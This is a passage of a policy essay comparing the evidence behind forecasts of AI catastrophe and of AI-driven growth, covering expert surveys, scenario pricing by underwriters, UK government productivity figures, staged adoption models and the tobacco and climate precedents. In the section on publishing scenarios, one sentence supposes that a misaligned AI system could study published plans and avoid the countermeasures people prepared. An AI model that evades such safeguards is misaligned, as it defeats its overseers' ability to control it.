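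Lohn would have each expert assess an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and he calculates the probability as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*). The concerned group's estimate of 0.25 could come from experts who claim to know very different amounts. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997.

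A policymaker ought to treat these two experts differently. The second expert's 25% is the ratio of two very small amounts of evidence, and if a little more evidence raised *C* from 0.001 to 0.002, her probability would rise to 40%. The 25% also depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves out the part she knows nothing about. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, she would report almost 50%.

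The sceptics and the concerned group might even agree about the evidence for catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would put the probability at 0.1%, and a member of the concerned group with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would put it at 25%. Both have the same Belief, 0.0005, and would differ only about the evidence that AI is safe. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both kinds of evidence, as Lohn acknowledges, but nobody asked the questions that would have settled whether they did.

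The method becomes less convincing when an analyst combines several experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, one standard rule for combining their estimates gives a Belief of 3% and another gives 4.2%. The answer therefore changes about tenfold depending on how the analyst interprets what the experts left unsaid. Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange results and that the three numbers are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as a probability is.

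Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the rules. When an expert gives a probability, the policymaker should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The answers would help most with claims that rest on ignorance alone. He suggests that high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively, but someone who knows nothing about an outcome must set its Plausibility at 100%. A developer could equally claim high Plausibility for the prediction that its next model will cure ageing. A danger with high Plausibility and almost no Belief resembles the "purely hypothetical" risks that the European judges in *Pfizer* refused to accept.

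### Pricing imagined disasters

An estimate of the total risk from AI may also leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing these omissions by having one group write detailed disaster scenarios and another estimate how likely and how damaging each would be.

Carpenter and colleagues adapt a method from the US Treasury, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., with 100 pounds of explosive, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Insurers work out what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In the AI version that Carpenter and colleagues sketch, a terrorist uses a model to develop a nerve agent and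 exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it.

Their procedure is a loop:

1. An agency writes one scenario, including the decisions at which somebody could have prevented the disaster.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The agency adds the result to its estimates for earlier scenarios and for disasters that have really occurred.
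4. It publishes the scenario and the revised total, then starts another.

If underwriters estimate that a scenario that has never happened has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year and would cost $50 billion, it adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who considered only past events would leave that amount out.

Carpenter and colleagues insist that underwriters, rather than the people who write the scenarios, estimate the probabilities. The writers' job is to imagine terrible things, and if they also supplied the probabilities, a vivid story might seem more likely than it is. Experienced underwriters can read the story sceptically and assign it a probability close to zero. This separation seems the most useful part of the proposal, and it would work as well for promised benefits. A developer could describe step by step how its model will lead to a new treatment, and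 people who have run drug trials could estimate how often such plans succeed.

The proposal's mathematics supports it less than it appears to. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks imagined disasters will get a lower total than one who includes them. The higher total is closer to the truth only if the underwriters' estimates are about right, and the proof assumes that their errors average out to zero. If the underwriters share the writers' anxiety, every round could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" for an imagined event.

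The Treasury's exercise is also a precedent for only half of the loop, because the Treasury asks insurers mainly to estimate what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. For AI, likelihood is harder to estimate than cost. A very detailed scenario makes losses easier to calculate, but the chance of a bomb going off at that exact place and time is almost zero, so underwriters have to judge how many similar attacks the scenario represents.

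Publishing scenarios is risky because terrorists could read them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. They also warn regulators against naively imposing the tightest restrictions just because someone has imagined a world-ending catastrophe.

### Which decisions the numbers can support

Survey estimates are most useful for ranking dangers. In the tournament, people who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. Pessimism may therefore raise all of a person's estimates without changing the ratios between them much. The experts' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 3% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear war, and the superforecasters' were 0.38% and 0.074%. Both groups rated AI about five times as likely to cause extinction, and a government dividing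 a research budget could use that ratio without deciding which group's estimates are right. But the ranking can change with the question. For catastrophes short of extinction, the superforecasters gave a higher risk for nuclear weapons (4%) than for AI (about 2%).

Regulators can also use the estimates to work out how much a programme must reduce the risk to justify its cost. The $10 billion AI safety programme discussed earlier had to lower the chance of extinction by one in 330,000 to pay for itself. That means removing about 0.08% of the risk if the superforecasters' median is right, or 0.01% if the AI experts' median is. An official who expects the programme to remove 1% of the risk can approve it without deciding which median is right. The $1 trillion programme would have to remove 8% of the risk by the superforecasters' median or 1% by the experts', so her decision could depend on which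 median she uses, and she has no good way to choose between them.

No survey figure seems strong enough by itself to justify restricting a product. The people burdened by the restriction could fairly ask for the basis of the figure, and the tournament forecasts were based mostly on intuition. For the same reason, a developer can't cite the superforecasters' 0.38% as evidence that a release is safe. Because the size of the risk remains uncertain, the regulator has to examine the particular steps by which a disaster could happen, for example by checking whether a model helps novices make a pathogen.

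Forecasts can help a regulator because they can be scored against what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting AI's performance on important tasks and its effects on the economy, where forecasters can build up a record. But the questions have to be chosen carefully. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy. A forecast of how many novices will succeed in next year's laboratory trial would be more useful to a regulator, and within a year she would know which forecasters to believe about the next trial.

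## Are projected benefits better supported than projected harms?

Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth seem better supported than survey estimates of catastrophe because economists base them partly on measured data, but the forecasts vary widely. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which AI raises productivity by anywhere from less than 1% to 35% over a decade. They work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which British ministers have attributed one of the best-known forecasts.

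### How economists build a growth forecast

Many of these forecasts multiply three numbers:

share of tasks AI could do × share of those tasks for which firms adopt it × average gain per task.

If AI could help with half of all work, firms used it for half of that work, and it raised productivity by 20% where they used it, the economy would become 5% more productive.

The first number is called exposure, and estimates range from 23% to 80%. Researchers estimate it by judging which tasks AI could perform. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well exposure predicts what happens to jobs.

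The gain per task is better supported. Bellon and colleagues give a range of 15% to 55%. The 15% comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of about 5,000 customer-support agents, who resolved more problems per hour once they had an AI assistant. The 55% comes from an experiment in which Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write the same small web server. Those with an AI tool finished in less than half the time that the others took. Both gains were measured, but forecasters who apply them to other workers, such as accountants or nurses, are guessing.

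Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains one of the lowest estimates. He puts exposure at about 20% of US work. He assumes that firms will find AI worth adopting for 23% of that work within ten years, a share he takes from a study of image recognition, and that it will cut the cost of each task by about 14%. The gain in productivity over the decade is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%.

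Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to roughly 1%.

The 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, by Joseph Briggs and colleagues, starts from almost the same exposure, with AI able to do about a quarter of current work. But it projects 1.5 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years after adoption becomes widespread, which compounds to 16%. If AI takes over the whole quarter, that implies a gain of about 64% per task.

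| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 25% |
| Share of those tasks adopted | 23% | All |
| Gain per task | 14% | 64% (implied) |
| Total | 0.66% | 16% |

Assuming full adoption would have raised Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 2.9%, and also assuming a 64% gain per task would have raised it to 12.8%. Adoption and the gain per task each account for a little more than a fourfold difference, while exposure accounts for very little. Part of the difference in gains is a matter of definition, because Goldman's figure includes the effect of extra investment and Acemoglu's 0.66% doesn't.

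The most important assumptions in Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts are predictions about what managers will do, and testing an AI model can't confirm them. Acemoglu assumes that 23% of the tasks AI could do will be profitable to automate. That figure comes from a study of one kind of AI, computer vision, and could easily be too low if the technology gets cheaper. Goldman Sachs assumes that firms will reorganise their work and make good use of the time they save.

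Newer forecasts depend on the same kind of prediction. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates that AI will add between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, worth £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. The lower figure assumes that firms mostly use off-the-shelf tools. BCG says that firms in the most exposed sectors must also build AI deeply into their work to reach the higher one.

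None of these calculations produces growth of 30% a year, because the formula gives a gain that stops once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI also speeding up invention, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Bellon and colleagues reasonably think this could make current estimates too low, but the experiments on call centres and programmers do not measure that effect.

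### The £47 billion attributed to the IMF

In April 2024 the IMF predicted that AI would raise UK productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024). The British government mentioned only the top of that range when it first described its coming AI plan, in a passage the OECD reproduces. But the government added that the gains depended on adoption and might come gradually.

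The claim that AI could be worth £47 billion a year comes from a UK government press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). People often cite the plan released with it, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, but the figure isn't in the plan. The press release makes the claim on the conditions that Britain fully embraces AI and that the gains are "fully realised", and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* repeats the sentence. According to The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*, the IMF supplied the percentage behind the figure, and the Treasury apparently converted it into pounds.

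Press reports soon dropped the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that AI "could be worth" £47 billion a year over a decade. Channelweb's *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity* gave that yearly average as the total for the whole decade, a tenth of the projected amount.

Even the correct version of the £47 billion figure is easy to misread. The government expects the economy to produce about £2.84 trillion in 2030, and 1.5% of that is £43 billion. So the £47 billion seems to be what AI would add each year on top of the previous year's gain. After ten years, AI would have made the economy roughly £450 billion larger, which fits the IMF's statement that the increase could be as much as 16%.

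The IMF's later work makes this look optimistic. *United Kingdom* (IMF, 2025) forecasts medium-term growth of 1.4% a year from all sources, less than the 1.5 points that ministers hoped to get from AI alone. Bellon and colleagues cite a range of 0.1% to 0.5% a year for AI's effect on UK productivity. At the rate the Treasury appears to have used to convert productivity gains into pounds, that is £3 billion to £16 billion a year, though extra investment would add to this.

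The headline figure in Clifford's plan, £400 billion by 2030, comes from a company with an interest in the answer. His footnote leads to a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. Skills England, a government agency, named that source when it repeated the figure (UK government, 2025), but a press release about its work credited only the plan, so a reader of the release would think that the government had produced the estimate. Google has also promoted the figure, although Weinstein (2025), in *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, concedes that half of it depends on workers adopting the technology.

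In January 2026 the government published a calculation that anyone can check. UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) starts from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to UK productivity growth. In the medium case, AI adoption rises from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034, by which time productivity is 10.1% higher. Adoption reaches 19.2% in 2030, so the gain that year is

10.1% × (19.2 ÷ 47) × £2,840 billion = £117 billion.

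The full range is £55 billion to £140 billion, and officials call it "highly uncertain". Even its upper end is far below the £400 billion, and below the £235 billion that five years of £47 billion increases would bring.

The published working makes it easy to find a flaw in the formula, which assigns about a tenth of AI's final gain to 2024, before any of the new adoption has happened. Counting only adoption after 2024 lowers the medium estimate to about £97 billion, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about adoption. Ministers have used the estimate selectively. A UK government press release on AI training mentioned only "up to £140 billion", though the government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) gave the whole range.

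Some of the policies would be justified even if the forecast were much smaller. The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity, which could pay for itself by producing a small part of even the lower estimated gains. The danger is that officials will use the £47 billion figure to argue that a safety rule costs too much. To support that argument, they would need to know how much of the gain the rule would delay, which none of these calculations measures.

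### The £45 billion behind public spending

The second figure comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which estimates that full digitisation could bring savings and productivity benefits of over £45 billion a year, equal to 4–7% of public spending. Civil Service World's *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* reports that a minister later divided this into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £10 billion from reducing fraud. These parts add up to £50 billion, and not all of them require AI.

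Officials had analysed tasks in the civil service and scaled up the result to the rest of the public sector, most of which does very different work. They assumed that AI could automate all routine tasks and a tenth of the others, Fudzilla reports. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as routine. Officials classed 62% of the most junior civil servants' work as routine, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said he didn't know what a routine task was and wasn't sure the government knew either. But he thought improvements worth £45 billion might be possible without spending cuts.

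The estimate also lacks a timetable and a cost. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that the government expects the benefits only "over the long term". The government considers £36 billion a conservative figure for automation and £72 billion the upper limit. The minister said the work would need substantial investment but couldn't yet say how much. UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* likewise found no agreed view on whether such improvements are feasible or what they would cost. OMB would be unlikely to approve a safety rule if the agency proposing it estimated the benefits but not the costs.

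Much of the £45 billion is the value of time saved, which is harder to put to other uses than money. If software saves a nurse half an hour a day, her hospital can use that half-hour either to treat more patients or to employ fewer nurses, and only employing fewer nurses frees money for something else. The minister expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be money of this kind, but didn't say how large.

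Prime Minister Keir Starmer nevertheless spoke of "£45 billion savings in efficiency", according to Pinsent Masons. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* describes how the figure also informed the 2025 Spending Review, in which the government promised much more investment in digital technology and AI. In May 2026 another minister told Parliament that the figure was "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 2026). Her description was fair, but she gave it about a year after the spending decisions.

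In 2025 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected that the claim of £45 billion in digital savings lacked a timetable and relied on extrapolation. Clark reports in *UK parliamentary committee warns £45B digital savings claim could undermine public sector* that in 2026 the committee warned that the claim could itself harm reform, because hype is no substitute for delivery and broken promises damage the government's credibility.

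The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the wider evidence in a briefing that May. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports that it found "recurring weaknesses". Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* lists several of them:

- researchers measure time saved more often than the quality or fairness of a service;
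- they often leave out the costs of introducing AI and what else the money could have bought;
- positive findings get more attention than null ones;
- AI companies pay for some of the studies or supply the tools.

The institute also objected to the circular method of asking a language model which tasks language models can do. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a report for Microsoft, used this method, with GPT-4 classifying the tasks, and forecast £550 billion by 2035. The method has some value because people can check a sample of the answers. But if the model overstates what language models can do, the forecast will be too high, much as a survey of worried people may overestimate the risk of extinction.

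The institute wants ranges instead of single figures, independent research, and measurement from the day a public body starts using a system. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* already tells officials to model best, middle and worst cases, so they have little reason to object to providing ranges.

### What firms and public bodies have measured

Measured gains from AI are real but patchy. Coyle, a Cambridge economist, reports that one English council says AI cut administrative time in adult social care by 44%, which helped it start clearing a backlog. She warns that spreading such successes across the public sector is a significant challenge.

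Surveys of larger groups suggest that most organisations haven't achieved productivity gains at scale. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 500 senior British decision-makers for Snowflake, which sells data software. *UK public sector cautious on AI productivity gains despite investment, research finds* (Horton, 2026) reports that 23% of organisations had seen productivity gains at scale, and 45% only in pilots or narrow uses. Snowflake has little reason to understate the gains, so the low figure is more believable than a high one would have been. But the survey recorded managers' impressions and didn't measure output.

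People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, deciding at random when they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how they affect programmers' speed now. It is still a good reason to distrust forecasts based on people's own estimates of the time they save.

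National statistics don't yet show a large effect either. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* finds that recent growth in UK productivity came mostly from sectors that use little AI, such as shops, cleaning and temporary staffing. In the sectors most exposed to AI, a fall in finance partly offset gains in computing and professional services. Together, these sectors added about 0.2 percentage points, and AI may not have caused that increase.

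The fact that AI has had almost no visible effect so far doesn't refute the larger forecasts. By the government's own adoption curve, only about 6% of the economy would have been using AI in the relevant way in 2025, too little to show up in national figures. But the data don't support the larger forecasts either, because they are also consistent with Acemoglu's low estimate.

### Three questions for medical and scientific claims

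Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI propose a simple check in *Validating Claims About AI*. They ask what someone is claiming, what was tested, and whether the two match.

Even experts with doctorates score only about 65% on one test of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of expertise in other sciences or on open-ended problems, and it doesn't establish that the model reasons like a scientist in general. Companies sometimes claim such general reasoning after testing only multiple-choice answers.

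The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported in January that AI now assists with a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, "speeding up diagnoses and improving care". The count shows that hospitals use the software, but to show that it speeds up diagnoses and improves care, someone would have to compare waiting times and patient outcomes with and without it.

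A minister also wrote that the health service is using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients. This claim is much better because it can be checked against the times hospitals record, but her foreword cites no study. A regulator would want to know which hospitals the claim covers, whether they changed anything else at the same time, and whether more patients recovered.

Claims about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, include both a confirmed result and an unconfirmed one. In 2020 independent judges compared its predictions with laboratory results that its developers hadn't seen, and found many of them nearly as accurate as experiments. Clifford's plan claims, without giving a source, that AlphaFold has saved the equivalent of 400 million years of researchers' time. You could get that number by assuming that each of the roughly 200 million structures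 in its public database saved two years of work. But scientists would never have studied most of those proteins in a laboratory, so most of that time wasn't saved. Neither AlphaFold's accuracy nor the time it saved shows how many new medicines will reach patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues intend their method for claims about risk too. Suppose a model scores well on written questions about viruses, and a campaigner concludes that it would let a novice make a virus. The test measured knowledge, but the claim is about laboratory work, so the score supports it no better than an exam score supports a claim that a model will cure a disease. The surveys behind the 5% chance of catastrophe and the 3.5% growth forecast also recorded only what experts believe.

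### Comparing the two sides

Projected benefits and projected harms are each too varied to say which group is better supported overall. The evidence for ordinary gains in office productivity is closer in strength to the evidence for ordinary fraud than to the evidence for an end to ageing.

| | Incremental gains | Transformative gains | Recurring harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Long, for earlier technologies; short for AI | None | Some, though AI's share is often unclear | None |
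| Method | Measured gains, assumed adoption | Models and opinion | Incident records and tests | Opinion, theory and tests of single steps |
| Interest of the claimant | Vendors, consultants, ministers | Developers and their investors | Sellers of security; developers may want to play it down | Campaigners and safety researchers; developers may gain either way |
| Can anyone check? | Within a few years, with a good baseline | Perhaps after decades | Within a few years, with good reporting | Some steps, but not the outcome in time to use it |
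| Cost of believing it wrongly | Wasted money, services cut too soon | Danger accepted for nothing | Useful products restricted | Very large gains lost |
| Cost of dismissing it wrongly | Slower growth | Cures and wealth delayed or lost | More victims | Possibly everything |

Incremental gains have the best track record, but that record is stronger for past technologies than for forecasts about them. *The Digital Efficiency Report* (Government Digital Service, 2012) estimated that putting British public services online by default could save £1.7–1.8 billion a year. In 2025 the UK government admitted that people still couldn't use nearly half of public services online. The two statements cover different sets of services, so we can't calculate how much of the saving was achieved. But they suggest that organisations change far more slowly than forecasters hope, which is why the Treasury tells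 planners to correct for optimism.

If people stand to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but not to reject it. BCG sells advice on the deep adoption that raises its projection from £400 billion to £1 trillion, but it also published its method, so critics can replace its assumptions with their own. Safety researchers may attract more funding if people fear AI, but their laboratory results are open to the same scrutiny. Developers' motives are harder to judge, because a company that calls its next model dangerously powerful may be giving an honest warning, advertising the product, or both.

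The government's £55–140 billion figure is easier to check than its £45 billion figure because it has a date. In 2030 we will know how large the economy is, though not how large it would have been without AI. A new AI Economics Institute, which the economist Simon Johnson will chair, is meant to track the effects using data from businesses. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a government pilot study that measures productivity across a representative sample of workers. Either the new institute or the pilot could replace an assumed gain per task with a measured one. The government's progress report is less useful because it counts 38 completed actions and £28.2 billion of investment, not extra output.

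The strongest reason to treat catastrophe differently is that a country can recover from growth that falls short of a forecast but might not recover from a catastrophe. But people who expect great benefits also argue from the consequences of being wrong. Clifford admits that nobody can say with certainty what AI will look like in ten years, then calls investment a "crucial asymmetric bet", because he thinks underinvesting is much riskier than overinvesting. This is close to the argument for precaution, except that the loss to avoid is a missed opportunity rather than a disaster. If a government accepts this reasoning when it decides on spending, it would be inconsistent to refuse to consider it when deciding on safety.

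Projections of incremental gains are therefore better supported than projections of catastrophe, and roughly as well supported as projections of recurring harms. Researchers have measured both incremental gains and recurring harms, and disagree mainly about how large they are and how far they will spread. A regulator can reasonably include half a percentage point of extra growth in her calculation, with a range around it, while giving much less weight to a survey estimate of extinction.

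Projections of transformative gains don't have this advantage, because growth of 30% a year and the end of most disease are as unprecedented as human extinction. Like projections of extinction, they usually depend on the arrival of AI far more capable than today's. Someone who expects such AI to cure ageing has therefore already accepted one premise of the argument for catastrophe, that such AI will arrive. They can still argue that people will keep control of it, but they need evidence for that beyond a growth forecast.

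## Does waiting bring the evidence in time?

A regulator who finds neither the projected catastrophes nor the projected cures well supported may wait until she knows more. Economists call the benefit of keeping her choice open in this way "option value." Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm does and she can still act on it.

### What may be hard to undo

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2005), Sunstein discusses an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which a government must decide whether to preserve an ancient redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the government preserves the forest, it can still allow logging next year, but it can't restore the forest once loggers have cleared it. A slightly higher expected benefit is therefore not enough reason to allow logging. Sunstein concludes that societies should sometimes pay a premium to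 avoid irreversible harm, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

He adds two qualifications. Almost everything is irreversible in some sense, so the loss must also be large or hard to replace. Regulation can be irreversible too. If a country spends heavily on cutting emissions and warming turns out to be mild, it can't get the money back. That is a reason to learn more before spending.

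Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, and so are the deaths of patients whose treatment a rule delayed. Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1977 the US Congress required a cancer warning on foods containing saccharin, a sweetener that had caused tumours in rats. Congress repealed the requirement in 2000, after researchers found that the tumours came from a process that doesn't seem to occur in people.

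### The testing rule over two years

We can put numbers on these options by extending the invented testing rule to two years. Testing still costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. This version ignores delayed benefits. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100 and an 80% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. After a year she learns which probability is correct, either from the tests or from reports that cost $0.1 billion.

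A year of testing gains $8 billion if the higher probability is true and loses $1.99 billion if the lower one is. Before she knows which, it is worth

0.2 × $8 billion − 0.8 × $1.99 billion = $0.008 billion,

so it barely pays for itself.

| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test now, repeal the rule if the risk proves low | $0.008 billion | $1.6 billion | About $1.61 billion |
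| Require reports now, test later if the risk proves high | −$0.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Test now, with no possibility of repeal | $0.008 billion | $0.008 billion | $0.016 billion |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then test | $0 | $0.008 billion | $0.008 billion |

Testing first is worth only about $0.1 billion more than reporting first, and reporting first would be better if testing delayed more than $108 million of benefits in the first year. Either option is worth about $1.5 billion more than a policy under which the regulator can't learn or can't change course, so learning and reversibility matter much more here than whether testing or reporting comes first.

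That lesson depends on her giving the higher probability only a 20% chance of being right. If she gave it 50%, testing would be worth about $3 billion in the first year. Testing that could never be repealed would be worth $6 billion over the two years, while reporting first would be worth only $3.9 billion. Flexibility is most valuable when the arguments for and against acting are nearly balanced, and a regulator who already has good evidence of danger loses a lot by waiting for more.

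The totals also assume that governments respond to what they learn. Suppose a legislature repeals a useless rule, or adopts a needed one, only half the time. Testing first is then worth about $0.8 billion and reporting first about $0.7 billion, so each loses about half its value. A legislature that expects to be slow can decide its response in advance, with a trigger that starts testing or an expiry date that ends it unless legislators renew it.

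The least realistic assumption is that she learns the true probability within a year. A year without a catastrophe would only lower her 20% to 19.8%, because that is the likely result in either case. She needs other evidence, such as tests of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

### Whether harm shows up without use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, the damage begins at an unknown date, and some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without damage makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. The best plan is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence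 in the technology's safety grows.

In their illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the damage takes 20 years on average to appear. The damage to an industry then equals between one and five times its output, and half the industries that adopted the technology cannot stop using it. The chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years without damage and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

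The model reaches the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly because it assumes that damage grows along with the technology's power. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a permanent harm that starts at $1 a year amounts to $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The jump is so large partly because 3.8% is just below the discount rate. The model can't handle growth of 4% or more, so it can't be used to assess forecasts of explosive growth. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

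The inputs are also unverified projections. Acemoglu and Lensman take the extra growth from a consultants' forecast, and they get the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They warn that these values are hugely uncertain. A regulator shouldn't rely on the 40 or 60 years, but the argument for starting where mistakes do the least damage doesn't depend on any particular number. That argument also supports intervention, because firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early.

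The model assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which society learns about harms only by using the technology.

Suppose one use of AI brings $1 billion a year in benefits, with a 28% chance that it also does $4 billion a year in damage. On average it loses $0.12 billion a year, so a regulator who could never learn more would forbid it. If she can allow it for a year and then withdraw it, she expects to lose $0.12 billion in the first year. She keeps it for a second year only if it proved harmless, so that year is worth 0.72 × $1 billion = $0.72 billion on average. The expected gain over the two years is $0.6 billion, so she should allow the trial even though she expects it to do net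 harm in the first year.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, full adoption loses $0.24 billion over the two years. Allowing it in 40% of cases is still worth about $0.03 billion, because any harm then has a 40% chance of appearing before everyone else adopts. More generally, Gans finds that learning from use favours faster adoption when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial.

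Each model fits some harms better than others. Researchers can learn a good deal about a medical device before hospitals buy it, but they can't find out in a laboratory how schools and students will adapt to AI over several years. Gans mostly sets aside catastrophic risk, which he associates with future systems rather than the AI of 2024. His argument works badly for that risk, because the first evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself.

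A limited release is a compromise between laboratory testing and full release. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans prefers small experiments to a pause and wants governments to make AI adoption easier to reverse. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a rule under which the regulator either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, after which she approves the product or withdraws it. They show that taxing expected harm generally works less well, because developers may be more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs.

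Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a model's release to learn about its dangers to society. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026. But trials are much better at finding common harms than rare ones. If a model causes a disaster once in a million uses, a trial with 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A larger trial would have a better chance, but it might reveal the danger by causing a disaster.

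### When governments waited, and when they needn't have acted

By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused it in men. A year later, a cancer doctor still urged Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Tobacco companies had spent a decade promoting doubt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that, by suppressing independent research, the companies weakened state laws and left consumers less able to choose. In 2014 the Surgeon General estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans over the previous 50 years. Nobody knows how many of them earlier regulation would have saved, but even 1% would be more than 200,000 people.

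The oil industry also promoted doubt about a danger its own researchers understood. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the warming that Exxon's scientists projected between 1977 and 2003 with what happened, and judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate. In public, the company stressed the uncertainty. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Countries that waited added carbon dioxide that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

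Climate change is a better comparison for AI than tobacco is. By 1965 researchers had already observed the harm from smoking, so the government was ignoring demonstrated evidence. Early warnings about warming were projections, though they rested on well-tested physics that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* prints statements about tobacco and climate beside a 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047 and invites readers to guess which is which. The similarity shows how easily an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand was wrong in 2024, since an honest sceptic would use the same words if the danger weren't real. *The California Report* says it isn't attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers.

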